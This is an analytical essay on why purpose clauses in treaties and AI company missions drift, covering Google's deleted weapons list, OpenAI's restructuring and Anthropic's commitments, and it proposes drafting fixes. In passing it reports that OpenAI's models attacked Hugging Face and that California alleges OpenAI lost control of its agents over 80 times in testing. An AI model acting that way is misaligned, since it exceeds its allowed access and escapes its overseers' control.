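Google included the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 IPO prospectus, though the words had no legal force. It made much more specific promises in June 2018, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google had decided not to renew it.

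Some of the principles were general, such as "be socially beneficial". Others listed applications that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google said it would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity and training.

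On 4 February 2025 Google replaced these principles with shorter ones that had no such list. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to build AI that "supports national security".

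Google's 2025 principles keep nearly the same general test as the 2018 version, which said Google would proceed where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. They also still refer to international law and human rights. The 2018 principles ruled out weapons whatever their benefits, but Google can now use its own judgment to weigh a weapon's benefits against its risks.

The list was precise enough for reporters to say exactly what Google had removed, but that precision did not enable anyone to prevent the removal. Google needed no vote, notice period or regulator's approval, whereas the United States had to give formal notice to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In practice only Google's employees could enforce the list, and they had lost influence since 2018. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli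 government.

The deletion does not prove that Google now builds weapons. In December 2025 the Pentagon made Google's Gemini model available to its staff, but the 2018 principles would also have allowed its use for office work.

### Does the market always win?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) asks whether a company's legal structure affects what it does. Lévesque teaches law at Queen's University in Canada and wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. It compares the practices of three companies with similar missions and different structures: Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI moved from a nonprofit to a PBC, and Anthropic combines a PBC with its trust. It also looks for ways to enforce the missions. Lévesque concludes that all three companies put profit first whenever it conflicts with the mission, because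 they must keep raising money to cover rising costs.

Much of the record supports this conclusion. Google deleted its list, OpenAI removed its profit caps, and Anthropic dropped its pause, despite their different legal forms. But Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon is an exception. If costly decisions like this one all count as marketing, no evidence could contradict the conclusion. The record better fits the narrower claim that companies give up commitments that would stop them from keeping pace with competitors, but can sometimes keep those that lose them a customer.

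The refusal does support Lévesque's doubts about legal structure. OpenAI, also a PBC, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said the contract still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The beliefs of the people in charge probably explain the difference better than corporate law does.

The comparison is also difficult because all three companies maintain that staying competitive serves their mission. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believe it can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument about raising capital, and Google's executives made one about democracies. A critic and a director could therefore agree on every fact about a decision and still disagree about whether it put profit ahead of the mission.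 For example, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. That could be a sacrifice for the mission or an ordinary decision to concentrate on what sells best.

Future conflicts will probably be harder than the one with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz estimates from the filing that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and has $131 billion on hand. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI could help build better AI. A safety rule that slowed AI-assisted development would conflict with the business plan on which Anthropic has just sold its shares.

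## What the cases share and whether AI commitments will follow

Anthropic's directors will probably have to decide soon whether "responsibly" permits racing faster to build AI with AI. The older clauses give some idea of how such decisions go. The table compares all nine cases on the same five questions.

| Clause and its undefined words | Who wanted a looser reading, and why | Who could overrule them | What changed | What held, and why |
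|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space: "peaceful purposes" | The United States, then other space powers, to use military satellites | Nobody | "Non-military" became "non-aggressive". Probably drift | Bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on lunar bases, which the treaty names |
| Nuclear supply: "peaceful purposes only" | India, to test an explosive | Nobody, though suppliers could cut it off | India acted on its reading, but its suppliers rejected it. Unclear | The later ban on any explosive device, through wording and inspection |
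| Whaling: "scientific research" | Japan, to keep its fleet working | The International Court of Justice, once Australia sued | A minor exemption supported a fleet. Largely drift | The duty to justify each catch, until Japan left |
| Seabed: "common heritage of mankind" | Industrialised states, for cheaper access | A special chamber, but not for American licences | Benefit shrank to a claim on revenue. Amendment | International permits, because an institution issues them |
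| Space mining: "benefit of all countries" | States and companies able to mine | Nobody | National laws allow ownership. Mixed | The ban on claiming territory, which nobody has yet had much reason to break |
| World Bank: "only economic considerations" | Management and large shareholders, to widen lending | The Bank's own board | Corruption and courts became economic. Leans towards drift | The exclusion of party politics, through a written legal opinion |
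| OpenAI: "benefits all of humanity" | OpenAI, to raise capital and sell widely | Two attorneys general | Benefit came to mean access. Much of it drift | Priority for safety, because the attorneys general insisted |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: "AGI" | OpenAI wanted a low bar, Microsoft a high one | At first nobody, later a planned panel | A profit threshold, then removal. Amendment | Dates and a payment cap, which replaced the term |
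| Anthropic and Google: "responsibly", "socially beneficial" | Both companies, to keep pace with rivals | Nobody outside, in practice | The pause and the weapons list went. Amendment, with some drift | Anthropic's two military limits, which named the uses |

The verdicts in the fourth column come from the working test for drift, not from a court or committee. A reader who gives more weight to the consent of borrowing governments could reasonably take the World Bank out of the drift group.

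The selection is also biased. Each clause is in the table because somebody disputed its meaning, so the table can't show how often purpose clauses change in meaning. The nine observations aren't independent either, since two come from the same space treaty and two concern OpenAI.

### Three explanations

Vagueness makes reinterpretation possible but does little to predict when it will happen. In the Antarctic Treaty, "peaceful purposes" has kept its strict meaning for more than sixty years. This may be because the treaty also contains a general ban on military measures, which makes its words less vague. But the whaling exemption had the same wording in 1950 as in 1990, and it caused little trouble until the moratorium.

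Another explanation is that nobody could overrule the bound party. The whaling judgment is the best evidence for this, because it changed what Japan could do under the permits while the text and Japan's motives stayed the same. However, the Antarctic Treaty's meaning has held even though a court can hear a dispute about it only if every state involved agrees. A reviewing body also does little if nobody asks it to rule, and Japan had been issuing permits for more than twenty years before anyone sued.

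Changes in what the bound party stood to gain best explain when these reinterpretations happened. The United States redefined "peaceful" when it needed spy satellites, Japan turned to the research exemption when commercial whaling closed, and OpenAI accepted investors when computing became expensive. This explanation also fits Antarctica, where armed forces have had little to gain.

India's case is harder to explain this way. Its interest in a nuclear explosion explains why it read the 1956 promise as it did, but not why that reading failed to gain acceptance. It failed because other governments controlled something India needed. Anthropic's refusal to drop its military limits doesn't fit the explanation either, since giving way would have been in its financial interest.

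My best guess is that reinterpretation starts when a party sees something new to gain from it, and that the new meaning lasts if nobody it affects can resist in a way that seriously hurts that party. I fitted this explanation to these cases after the fact.

### Reasonable responses to new facts

Many of the bound parties had good reasons for changing their minds. Satellites made a surprise attack less attractive, the World Bank's loans failed where officials stole the money, and OpenAI's computing costs exceeded any plausible donations. A clause meant to last has to apply to facts its drafters did not know, which is why the International Court of Justice gave "comercio" its modern meaning. On this view, the changes described as "drift" are a form of learning.

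But if the bound parties were only learning, some of the lessons should have been unwelcome. Someone on the bound side chose a stricter reading at least three times (Japan's parliament on space, the World Bank's general counsel on human rights in 2006, and Anthropic on pausing), but none of those readings lasted.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because strict readings that everyone accepts cause no dispute and would not be in the table. New facts and self-interest also tend to occur together, so it matters more whether someone without a stake checked the facts. In the whaling case the judges did, and Japan could not justify its target of 850 whales.

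### Amoral drift

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, offer a theory of why companies abandon their scruples, a process they call "amoral drift". The term refers to a change in a company's conduct, not in the meaning of its founding text, but a company with a vague mission can reinterpret that mission to fit its new conduct.

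Suppose a company has a million shares and two ways to operate. The clean way earns $100 million and harms nobody. The dirty way earns $150 million but does $60 million of damage to outsiders, leaving society $10 million worse off than the clean way. Every shareholder counts a dollar of damage as a 90-cent loss, but only when they feel responsible for it.

If the company holds a vote, a woman with one share knows her vote matters only if it decides the result, so she votes as though it will. The clean way is worth $100 to her and the dirty way $96 ($150 minus 90 per cent of $60), so she votes for the clean way, as does everyone else.

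Suppose there is no vote, and a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 a share. The shares trade at $100 because investors expect the company to stay clean. The bidder will buy however many shares people offer, and announces that if he gets more than half, he will force out the remaining owners at $110. If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold has $120 and can buy back in for $100. If it succeeds, she has $120 instead of $110. Selling is better either way, and one share in a million will almost never decide the outcome, so she hardly feels responsible for the damage. Everyone therefore sells, and the bidder pays $120 million, switches to the dirty way and makes $30 million.

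Nobody has a matching reason to clean up a dirty company, since a buyer would have to pay at least $150 million for a business that would earn $100 million once it was clean. This assumes that buyers get no satisfaction from preventing harm, which is questionable, but few people would pay $50 million for that satisfaction.

The takeover scenario hardly applies to AI developers. Hart and Zingales concede that American law now makes it difficult to force such low prices on shareholders, and that companies' defences against hostile bids in effect require a vote. Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's nonprofit would also make a takeover harder. Pressure remains, however, on boards that believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they must maximise the share price.

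*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that pressure is more likely to come from employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot replace. The main evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff, and 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The next sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter acknowledges that it is speculating about motives, and some employees may simply have thought the board was wrong.

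Fried and Reiter instead conclude from the episode that people appointed to guard a mission can also do too much. Their other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it left independent directors in charge of the social mission. In 2021 the directors announced an end to sales through the company's Israeli licensee, and Unilever responded by giving the licensee permanent rights. If Fried and Reiter are right, a board with formal power but little support can hasten the change it is trying to stop.

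Competition adds to the pressure. Hart and Zingales consider two rivals selling the same product. The clean one has higher costs and loses the market, so the damage happens anyway. They ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do if you didn't, and leave the question open. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pause.

The wording of the companies' commitments does little to prevent such reinterpretation. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that governments and AI companies all promise to serve the public interest without agreeing on what it requires. For example, people can defend opposite rules on political persuasion by chatbots as serving the public. Some companies have consulted outsiders. Anthropic, for instance, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. But in most such exercises,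 the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

### How companies differ from states

Most governments in the older cases faced no outsider who could compel them to do anything, but OpenAI faces several. According to Not For Private Gain, the 2025 agreements require OpenAI's senior executives to meet with staff of the attorneys general at least quarterly, and allow the attorneys general to hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine major transactions.

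The officials have also used their general powers. Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) reported an investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection. Delaware subpoenaed OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California went further in November and sued both the nonprofit and the company (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it gave investigators little beyond public material.

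This is real enforcement, but it may not settle what the mission means. California is suing under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, so it could win without a court interpreting "benefits all of humanity". The officials' strongest legal power over the mission itself comes from charity law, which matters at OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. Neither Google nor Anthropic has a nonprofit parent.

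A company's mission also has a single author, who has usually explained it on the record. Anyone can compare OpenAI's conduct with what Altman told Congress about profit caps, whereas each government could sign the 1967 space treaty with its own idea of "peaceful". But a single author can also announce a new explanation without another party's agreement.

Staff scrutiny has both strengthened and weakened company commitments. Google's employees helped bring about its list of banned applications in 2018, while OpenAI's employees brought back the chief executive whom the board responsible for its mission had dismissed.

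The dispute over OpenAI's purpose arose soon enough that its founders could testify about it in 2026, whereas nobody could question the negotiators of 1858. But OpenAI also changed quickly, and it finished restructuring during the 21 months that Musk's federal suit took to reach a verdict.

The power to amend also matters. The World Bank reinterpreted its Articles partly because they were so hard to change. A company can often just edit the page, as Google did, and although the change is public, nobody can stop it. AI companies will therefore most likely amend their specific promises and keep their broad mission sentences, which are easy to keep and would be embarrassing to delete. They will probably continue to reinterpret those sentences to suit the business. This should happen most slowly on safety at OpenAI, where officials have a written rule to enforce.

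### Early signs

In the older cases, some of the best evidence stayed secret for years, including the 1959 instruction to look for a convenient definition of "peaceful". Companies disclose more, especially once they sell shares.

A change of verb in the mission is worth checking for first. OpenAI promised to "ensure" that AGI benefits humanity, and its lawyers later wrote "develop". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government could be read as making useful AI tools the main way of serving the mission. Tax filings, certificates and share prospectuses restate missions regularly, so comparing the wording takes minutes. It also produces false alarms, and the fuss over the missing word "safely" was partly one.

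A promise that comes to depend on what rivals do is a stronger sign, because the company can usually find a rival behaving worse. Such a change would be easy to date in Anthropic's safety policy because its versions are numbered.

It would also be a bad sign if a contract defined AGI or safety in terms of revenue. The public learned of the $100 billion definition of AGI through a leak. A company that lists its shares in the United States must file its most important contracts, though it can black out parts of them.

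Another sign is that a bound party reduces the number of people who can overrule it. Japan did this in 2015, when it withdrew whaling disputes from the Court's jurisdiction before starting its new hunt. A company can do something similar by reincorporating in another state, amending its certificate to weaken a trust or nonprofit, or filling the supervising board with members of its own board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the two directors who joined OpenAI in July 2026 sit on both of its boards.

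Finally, court testimony by the chair of OpenAI's safety committee is the only reason outsiders know that the committee has requested delays. OpenAI's annual report on its mission would be the natural place to list refusals and delays. If the report gives figures for users and grants but omits delays, readers will not be able to tell whether the committee ever disagrees with the company.

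## Drafting choices that resist reinterpretation

Although a drafter cannot stop a company or government from wanting something new, the drafter can affect how openly it must change course and who will be able to object. Several drafting choices bear on this, and the clauses already described give evidence on most of them.

### Forbidden acts and firm wording

When a treaty names forbidden acts, compliance becomes a question of fact rather than an argument about aims. An inspector can see whether there is a military base on the Moon without deciding what "peaceful" means. The Nuclear Suppliers Group used the same method in 1978 when it ruled out any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose.

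People read a list of prohibitions as complete, which weakens it. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit, so lawyers infer that states may put conventional weapons there. The Antarctic Treaty avoids this problem because its list only gives examples of what its general ban covers. A company could easily copy this approach.

*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) provides the best evidence on firm wording. It studies the Paris Principles, a non-binding UN standard for national human rights institutions, which are independent agencies that monitor their own governments. Firm and vague terms are normally hard to compare, because negotiators tend to save firm wording for what is easy to do. The Paris Principles largely avoided this problem by accident. At a three-day workshop in 1991, four representatives of existing institutions drafted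 the text behind the scenes. The other participants adopted it on the last day without debate, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged two years later.

Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards for national human rights institutions, such as the power to investigate without waiting for a complaint, and recorded which ones 107 countries had adopted. The Paris Principles recommend eight firmly, mostly with the verb "shall", and nine weakly, mostly with "may". They omit the other five. The firmly recommended safeguards do not seem to have been easier to adopt, since institutions older than the Principles had 63 per cent of them and 64 per cent of the weakly recommended ones.

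For countries that set up institutions after 1991, the estimated chance of including a safeguard was 55 per cent if the Principles omitted it and 74 per cent if they recommended it firmly. A weak recommendation had no more effect than an omission. The gap was wider in authoritarian states, where the figures were 42 and 81 per cent. In those states the chance of including a weakly recommended safeguard was also lower after the Principles (44 per cent) than before them (64 per cent). Linos and Pegram suspect that governments put their effort into the firm items and did less about the rest, but they treat this as tentative because the comparison is between different countries. In Chile a minister defended an institution that could not receive individual complaints by pointing out that the Principles did not make this power indispensable.

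A company that wants credit for responsibility while giving up as little as possible is in a similar position to those authoritarian governments, so one would expect it to keep its firm promises and neglect the vague ones. OpenAI's record only partly fits this pattern. It appointed its second independent director ahead of the deadline, but its annual mission report, which also had a deadline, has not appeared. The study is a limited guide to companies because it measured the powers that governments wrote down, not how anyone later interpreted them. Governments also received the Principles from outside, whereas companies usually write their own commitments and can leave out whatever would be hard.

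### Stated intent and priority

A party bound by a commitment can nearly always offer a respectable reason for what it does. Some tests are therefore based on conduct rather than the stated reason, like the one the judges applied in 2014 when they compared Japan's whale catch with the needs of its research. Drafters can write such a test into the text. For example, a clause could let an AI developer withhold safety research only if an outside reviewer can identify the misuse that publication would make easier, however sincere the developer's concerns are.

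This kind of test still lets the bound party choose its aims, and Japan responded with a smaller catch and longer explanations. Companies also start from nearly the opposite rule, because Delaware law broadly protects directors' decisions. A company that wanted a stricter test would have to accept it by contract.

A priority rule settles a conflict before anyone knows who will lose. The UN Charter's priority rule let the Security Council override whatever right Iran had to enrich uranium. California obtained a rule requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. But such a rule has no effect until somebody admits there is a conflict, and AI companies generally maintain that staying competitive serves their missions. Priority rules work better when outsiders can tell apart the things being ranked, so "No release without a certificate, whatever the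 delay costs" is easier to enforce than "safety before profit".

Drafters can also strip a text of its effect by giving other terms priority over it. The 1994 seabed Agreement, for example, reaffirmed "common heritage" but gave priority to its own market-friendly terms. Anyone reading a purpose clause therefore needs to check which terms override it.

### Reviewers, inspectors and people who can sue

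Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book on treaty design, describes a random sample of 234 treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders recorded the problem each treaty addressed, and another recorded its provisions. About half the treaties provide for settling disputes. Koremenos argues that governments provide for an outside body to settle disputes when the parties would be tempted to cheat, and mostly don't otherwise.

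In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, a working paper on the same sample, Koremenos and Hong (2012) rated 39 per cent of the human rights treaties as vague to some degree, compared with 2 per cent of the economic ones. They also report that less precise treaties are more likely to delegate disputes to an international body, which can then interpret the vague terms. Most AI companies' missions also contain vague terms, but the companies have no such body to interpret them.

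The sample contains only treaties that entered into force, so it is better evidence of what governments find worth agreeing on than of what makes them comply. Governments also bargain with each other, while a company usually writes its mission alone. But OpenAI followed the pattern when it had a counterpart, agreeing with Microsoft that an expert panel would judge whether the vague term "AGI" applies.

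The reviewer should not depend on the bound party for its position. The World Bank's general counsel restrained the Bank, but was an employee whose opinions the board could ignore. A reviewer also needs some support inside the organisation. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but had to reinstate him within days.

Inspection gives the reviewer facts that the bound party did not select. Just over half the treaties in Koremenos's sample provide for monitoring, though in some cases governments only report on themselves. International organisations help monitor compliance with 63 per cent of the disarmament treaties, but with fewer than a quarter of the other security treaties. This suggests that governments accept outside inspectors mainly where a hidden breach would be dangerous.

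That reasoning applies to advanced AI, but the technique is harder to transfer. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material, but nothing goes missing when a company uses a model for a purpose it has ruled out, so inspectors would depend on the company's own usage records. A reporting duty should therefore specify what to report, such as every release that a safety committee refused or delayed. Public grades may also help. Linos and Pegram suspect that the firm safeguards spread quickly partly because a network of human rights institutions gave an "A" to members that had them all.

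A clause can give the people it is meant to protect standing to bring a case themselves. Trade unions can complain to the International Labour Organization's supervisory bodies, which helped to establish the right to strike. An AI company's customers, or people who lose work to its products, have no comparable way to enforce its mission. With wider standing, competitors might sue to slow a rival down, as OpenAI accused Elon Musk of doing. One compromise is to name a few organisations that may sue. The clause should also count each new breach separately, or the time limit for suing will run out before a gradual change is complete, as it did in Musk's case.

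### Entrenchment and notice

Entrenchment makes a text hard to amend, but the national constitutions that last tend to be fairly easy to amend. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) reports that they also tend to be detailed and to come from a process that many groups took part in. Only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. An earlier version of the study, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), counted 792 constitutions in independent states since 1789. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82.

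*The Endurance of State Constitutions* (Friedman, 2014) summarises three reasons Elkins and colleagues give for why detail might help a constitution last. Drafters who work out details deal in advance with some later pressures, they spend so much effort that they are reluctant to start again, and interest groups have a reason to keep a detailed text up to date. The brief, rigid US Constitution is the great exception. Elkins and colleagues compare it with Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 while smoking, drinking port and eating about two pounds of chocolate a week.

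However, this study counts a constitution as surviving until somebody suspends it or replaces it outside its own amendment procedure, even if courts have thoroughly reinterpreted it. According to the 2007 draft, a leader who finds the constitution inconvenient can amend it, obtain a favourable interpretation or discard it. Making amendment harder leaves the other two options, and the World Bank chose interpretation.

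Companies usually have the opposite problem, because a board and a friendly majority of shareholders can amend almost anything. The argument from effort is also weak for a mission that a few founders wrote without opposition. It may be more useful to entrench the choice of interpreter. Anthropic has partly done this by giving its trust a share that elects a majority of the board, though the trust's powers can still change.

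Requiring notice before a change gives opponents time to respond but no veto. The United States had to give six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Koremenos finds that notice periods in withdrawal clauses follow systematic patterns, so negotiators evidently think about them. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before it rewords its corporate mission, but no notice before it reinterprets the existing wording. A better clause would require a company to publish any new interpretation before relying on it. It should also state that silence is not consent, because silence can count as consent under treaty law.

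### A rule for doubt

A clause can state which side loses when the evidence is unclear. Many courts apply a similar rule to insurance policies, reading ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. None of the clauses in the earlier cases has such a rule, so its effect on them can only be guessed. In the whaling case, it would have answered whether gaps in Japan's explanations should count against Japan, as Judge Abraham complained the majority had counted every one.

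A rule for resolving doubt is harder to write when either reading of a clause could protect people. If directors are unsure whether to release a model that may help both doctors and hackers, an instruction to choose the more beneficial course doesn't help them decide. The drafter has to specify whether wrongly releasing a model is worse than wrongly withholding it.

### Redrafting OpenAI's mission

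To turn "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" into duties that a court could enforce, lawyers would have to pick particular harms and benefits, because no court can test whether something benefits everyone. A sensible first draft might cover safety and money (the terms and figures here are invented).

1. The company shall not release a covered model until an expert panel certifies that it meets the company's published safety standard.
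2. A covered model is any model that the company trains with more than a stated amount of computing power.
3. The company shall pay 5 per cent of its annual profits from covered models into a fund for people in low-income countries.
4. The company shall put these duties before its shareholders' interests.
5. The attorney general of Delaware shall appoint the panel and may enforce this clause in court.

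A well-advised company could avoid most of this clause without breaking it. It could keep its strongest model in-house and use it to run its research, since internal use is not release. It could train a model to just below the threshold, improve it later and count the later training separately. It could have a subsidiary do the training, because the clause covers only what "the company" trains. The company also writes the safety standard, so it could lower the standard before asking for a certificate.

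Profit is the easiest term to avoid. If covered models bring in $20 billion and the accountants allocate $21 billion in computing and salary costs to them, the fund receives nothing. The priority rule would rarely apply, because the directors could find that growth pays for safety and therefore doesn't conflict with it. If these methods failed, the board and shareholders could delete the clause.

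The lawyers might repair it like this.

1. Until the panel certifies that a covered model meets the panel's own safety standard, neither the company nor any business it controls or licenses shall use the model, except in tests the panel has approved.
2. A covered model is any model that reaches a set score on the panel's capability tests, or that took more than a stated amount of computing power to build, counting all later training and every earlier model used to make it.
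3. The company shall pay 1 per cent of the whole group's annual revenue into the fund.
4. Cost, delay and the conduct of competitors do not excuse a breach.
5. The attorney general shall appoint the panel, which may inspect any model, record or data centre without warning. The attorney general or any of five named organisations may sue within three years of learning of a breach, and each day of forbidden use is a new breach.
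6. The company shall publish any change to this clause, or to its reading of it, 180 days in advance. A change to the text needs the attorney general's consent. Silence is not consent.
7. In case of doubt, a model is covered and a use is forbidden.

On $20 billion of revenue, the company would now owe at least $200 million, however it allocated its costs. It would need a certificate to use the model in-house and an official's consent to delete the clause.

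Several gaps remain. The clause leaves unclear whether training a model is a "use". If it is, the rule for doubt forbids building the model that the panel is supposed to test, and if it isn't, the company may train whatever it likes. Approved tests can also go wrong, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. The attorney general, who is elected in a state that wants companies to stay, might appoint a lenient panel. The staff could leave and build the same model elsewhere, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. The panel is also biased toward caution, because people will blame it for a disaster but seldom for delaying a useful model.

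The largest gap in the repaired clause is that it no longer addresses benefit to all of humanity. A company could obey every line and still put millions of people out of work, or sell a certified model to a government that uses it to watch its citizens. The lawyers would probably keep the original sentence as a preamble, but only to guide a court on questions the rules don't cover.

### What precision costs

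Exact lists go out of date. Ginsburg (2010), in *Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement*, points out that a quarter of Germany's 1871 constitution was about railways and the telegraph. A threshold for computing power would probably become outdated much faster, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power.

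Strict texts can also lose signatories. The Moon Agreement was more specific about sharing benefits than the Outer Space Treaty and attracted far fewer parties. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have set up human rights institutions sooner if the firm recommendations had been looser. For a company, strict commitments may deter investors, as OpenAI's lawyers said of its profit caps.

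Parties may also repeal or abandon a firm promise because it is hard to reinterpret. Google deleted its list of banned applications, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and Japan left the whaling convention. If a looser promise would still have influenced them somewhat, the firm one may have been worse. However, Linos and Pegram's results give little reason to expect much from loose promises.

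### Whether precision prevents change

The evidence suggests that precise wording mainly makes change visible. *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length* cites research by Versteeg and Zackin confirming that longer constitutions are amended more often. This doesn't prove that detail causes amendment, because amendments add words. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that detail prevents change, and it fits the view that people who want to change a detailed text have to write the change down.

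Ginsburg explains that people who might resist a violation often hold back because they don't know whether others see it as one. A written rule can give them a shared definition, so each can expect the others to object too. A precise rule also shows when a breach occurred, which would have helped in Musk's case.

Seeing a change does not help if nobody can act on it, as when Google deleted its list. The bans that held in Antarctica and in nuclear trade were precise, but governments could also inspect and suppliers could cut off a buyer.

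A finding about wartime treaties suggests that clarity may matter more for voluntary promises than for binding ones. Koremenos and Hong quote James Morrow's study of how armies treat prisoners of war, which found that the clarity of the rules had a measurable effect when at least one side had not ratified the relevant treaty, but not when both had. Most AI safety commitments are voluntary, so clear wording might be especially helpful for them. But the finding may not apply to AI companies, because armies can retaliate against each other's prisoners and the public has no similar way to respond to a company.

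### The defence of vagueness

Vague wording often makes agreement possible, and negotiators rely on it heavily. *Climate Change Agreements* (Bellinger, 2016) recommends a paper by Sue Biniaz, a former State Department lawyer, on punctuation and 30 other devices for settling differences in climate talks. When states in the Americas negotiated a human rights convention, 12 of the 23 members allowed some abortions. They agreed to protect life "in general, from the moment of conception", and the words "in general" let all of them accept the article.

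Koremenos and Hong explain when imprecise wording is worthwhile. Suppose two governments want a treaty on women's rights at work. On a scale from 1 to 10, one already applies a standard of 8 and the other a standard of 6, and each would rather have no treaty than change its own law. A precise text would keep one of them out. Wording that covers both standards lets both join and still requires a country at 3 to improve. Koremenos and Hong expect such treaties to become more precise as countries' standards converge.

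This works because neither government is worse off if the other keeps its own standard. It fails in arms control, where a country that disarms further than its rival may regret signing. On that reasoning, AI companies could leave promises to share benefits fairly loose, since one company's generosity does not endanger another. Promises to slow down are closer to arms control and need common, exact terms, as the companies effectively concede when they argue that pausing alone is pointless.

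Ginsburg adds that the right amount of detail depends on the kind of uncertainty. People should want detail if they fear that others will hold power, and room to adjust if they fear that circumstances will change. Both fears are reasonable about AI. Ginsburg thinks the fear about power usually matters more, which would explain why founders who expect to stay in control like broad missions. The public has no seat on the board, so it has more reason to ask for detail.

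The US Constitution is the usual example of successful vagueness. Boston Review attributes its endurance partly to changes in the meaning of broad terms such as "commerce" and "equal protection". Supreme Court justices made many of those changes, and presidents could not decide alone what the words meant. OpenAI's broad charitable purpose was similarly useful in 2025. Its founders had not foreseen the restructuring when they wrote that purpose ten years earlier, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware could still use it to demand conditions.
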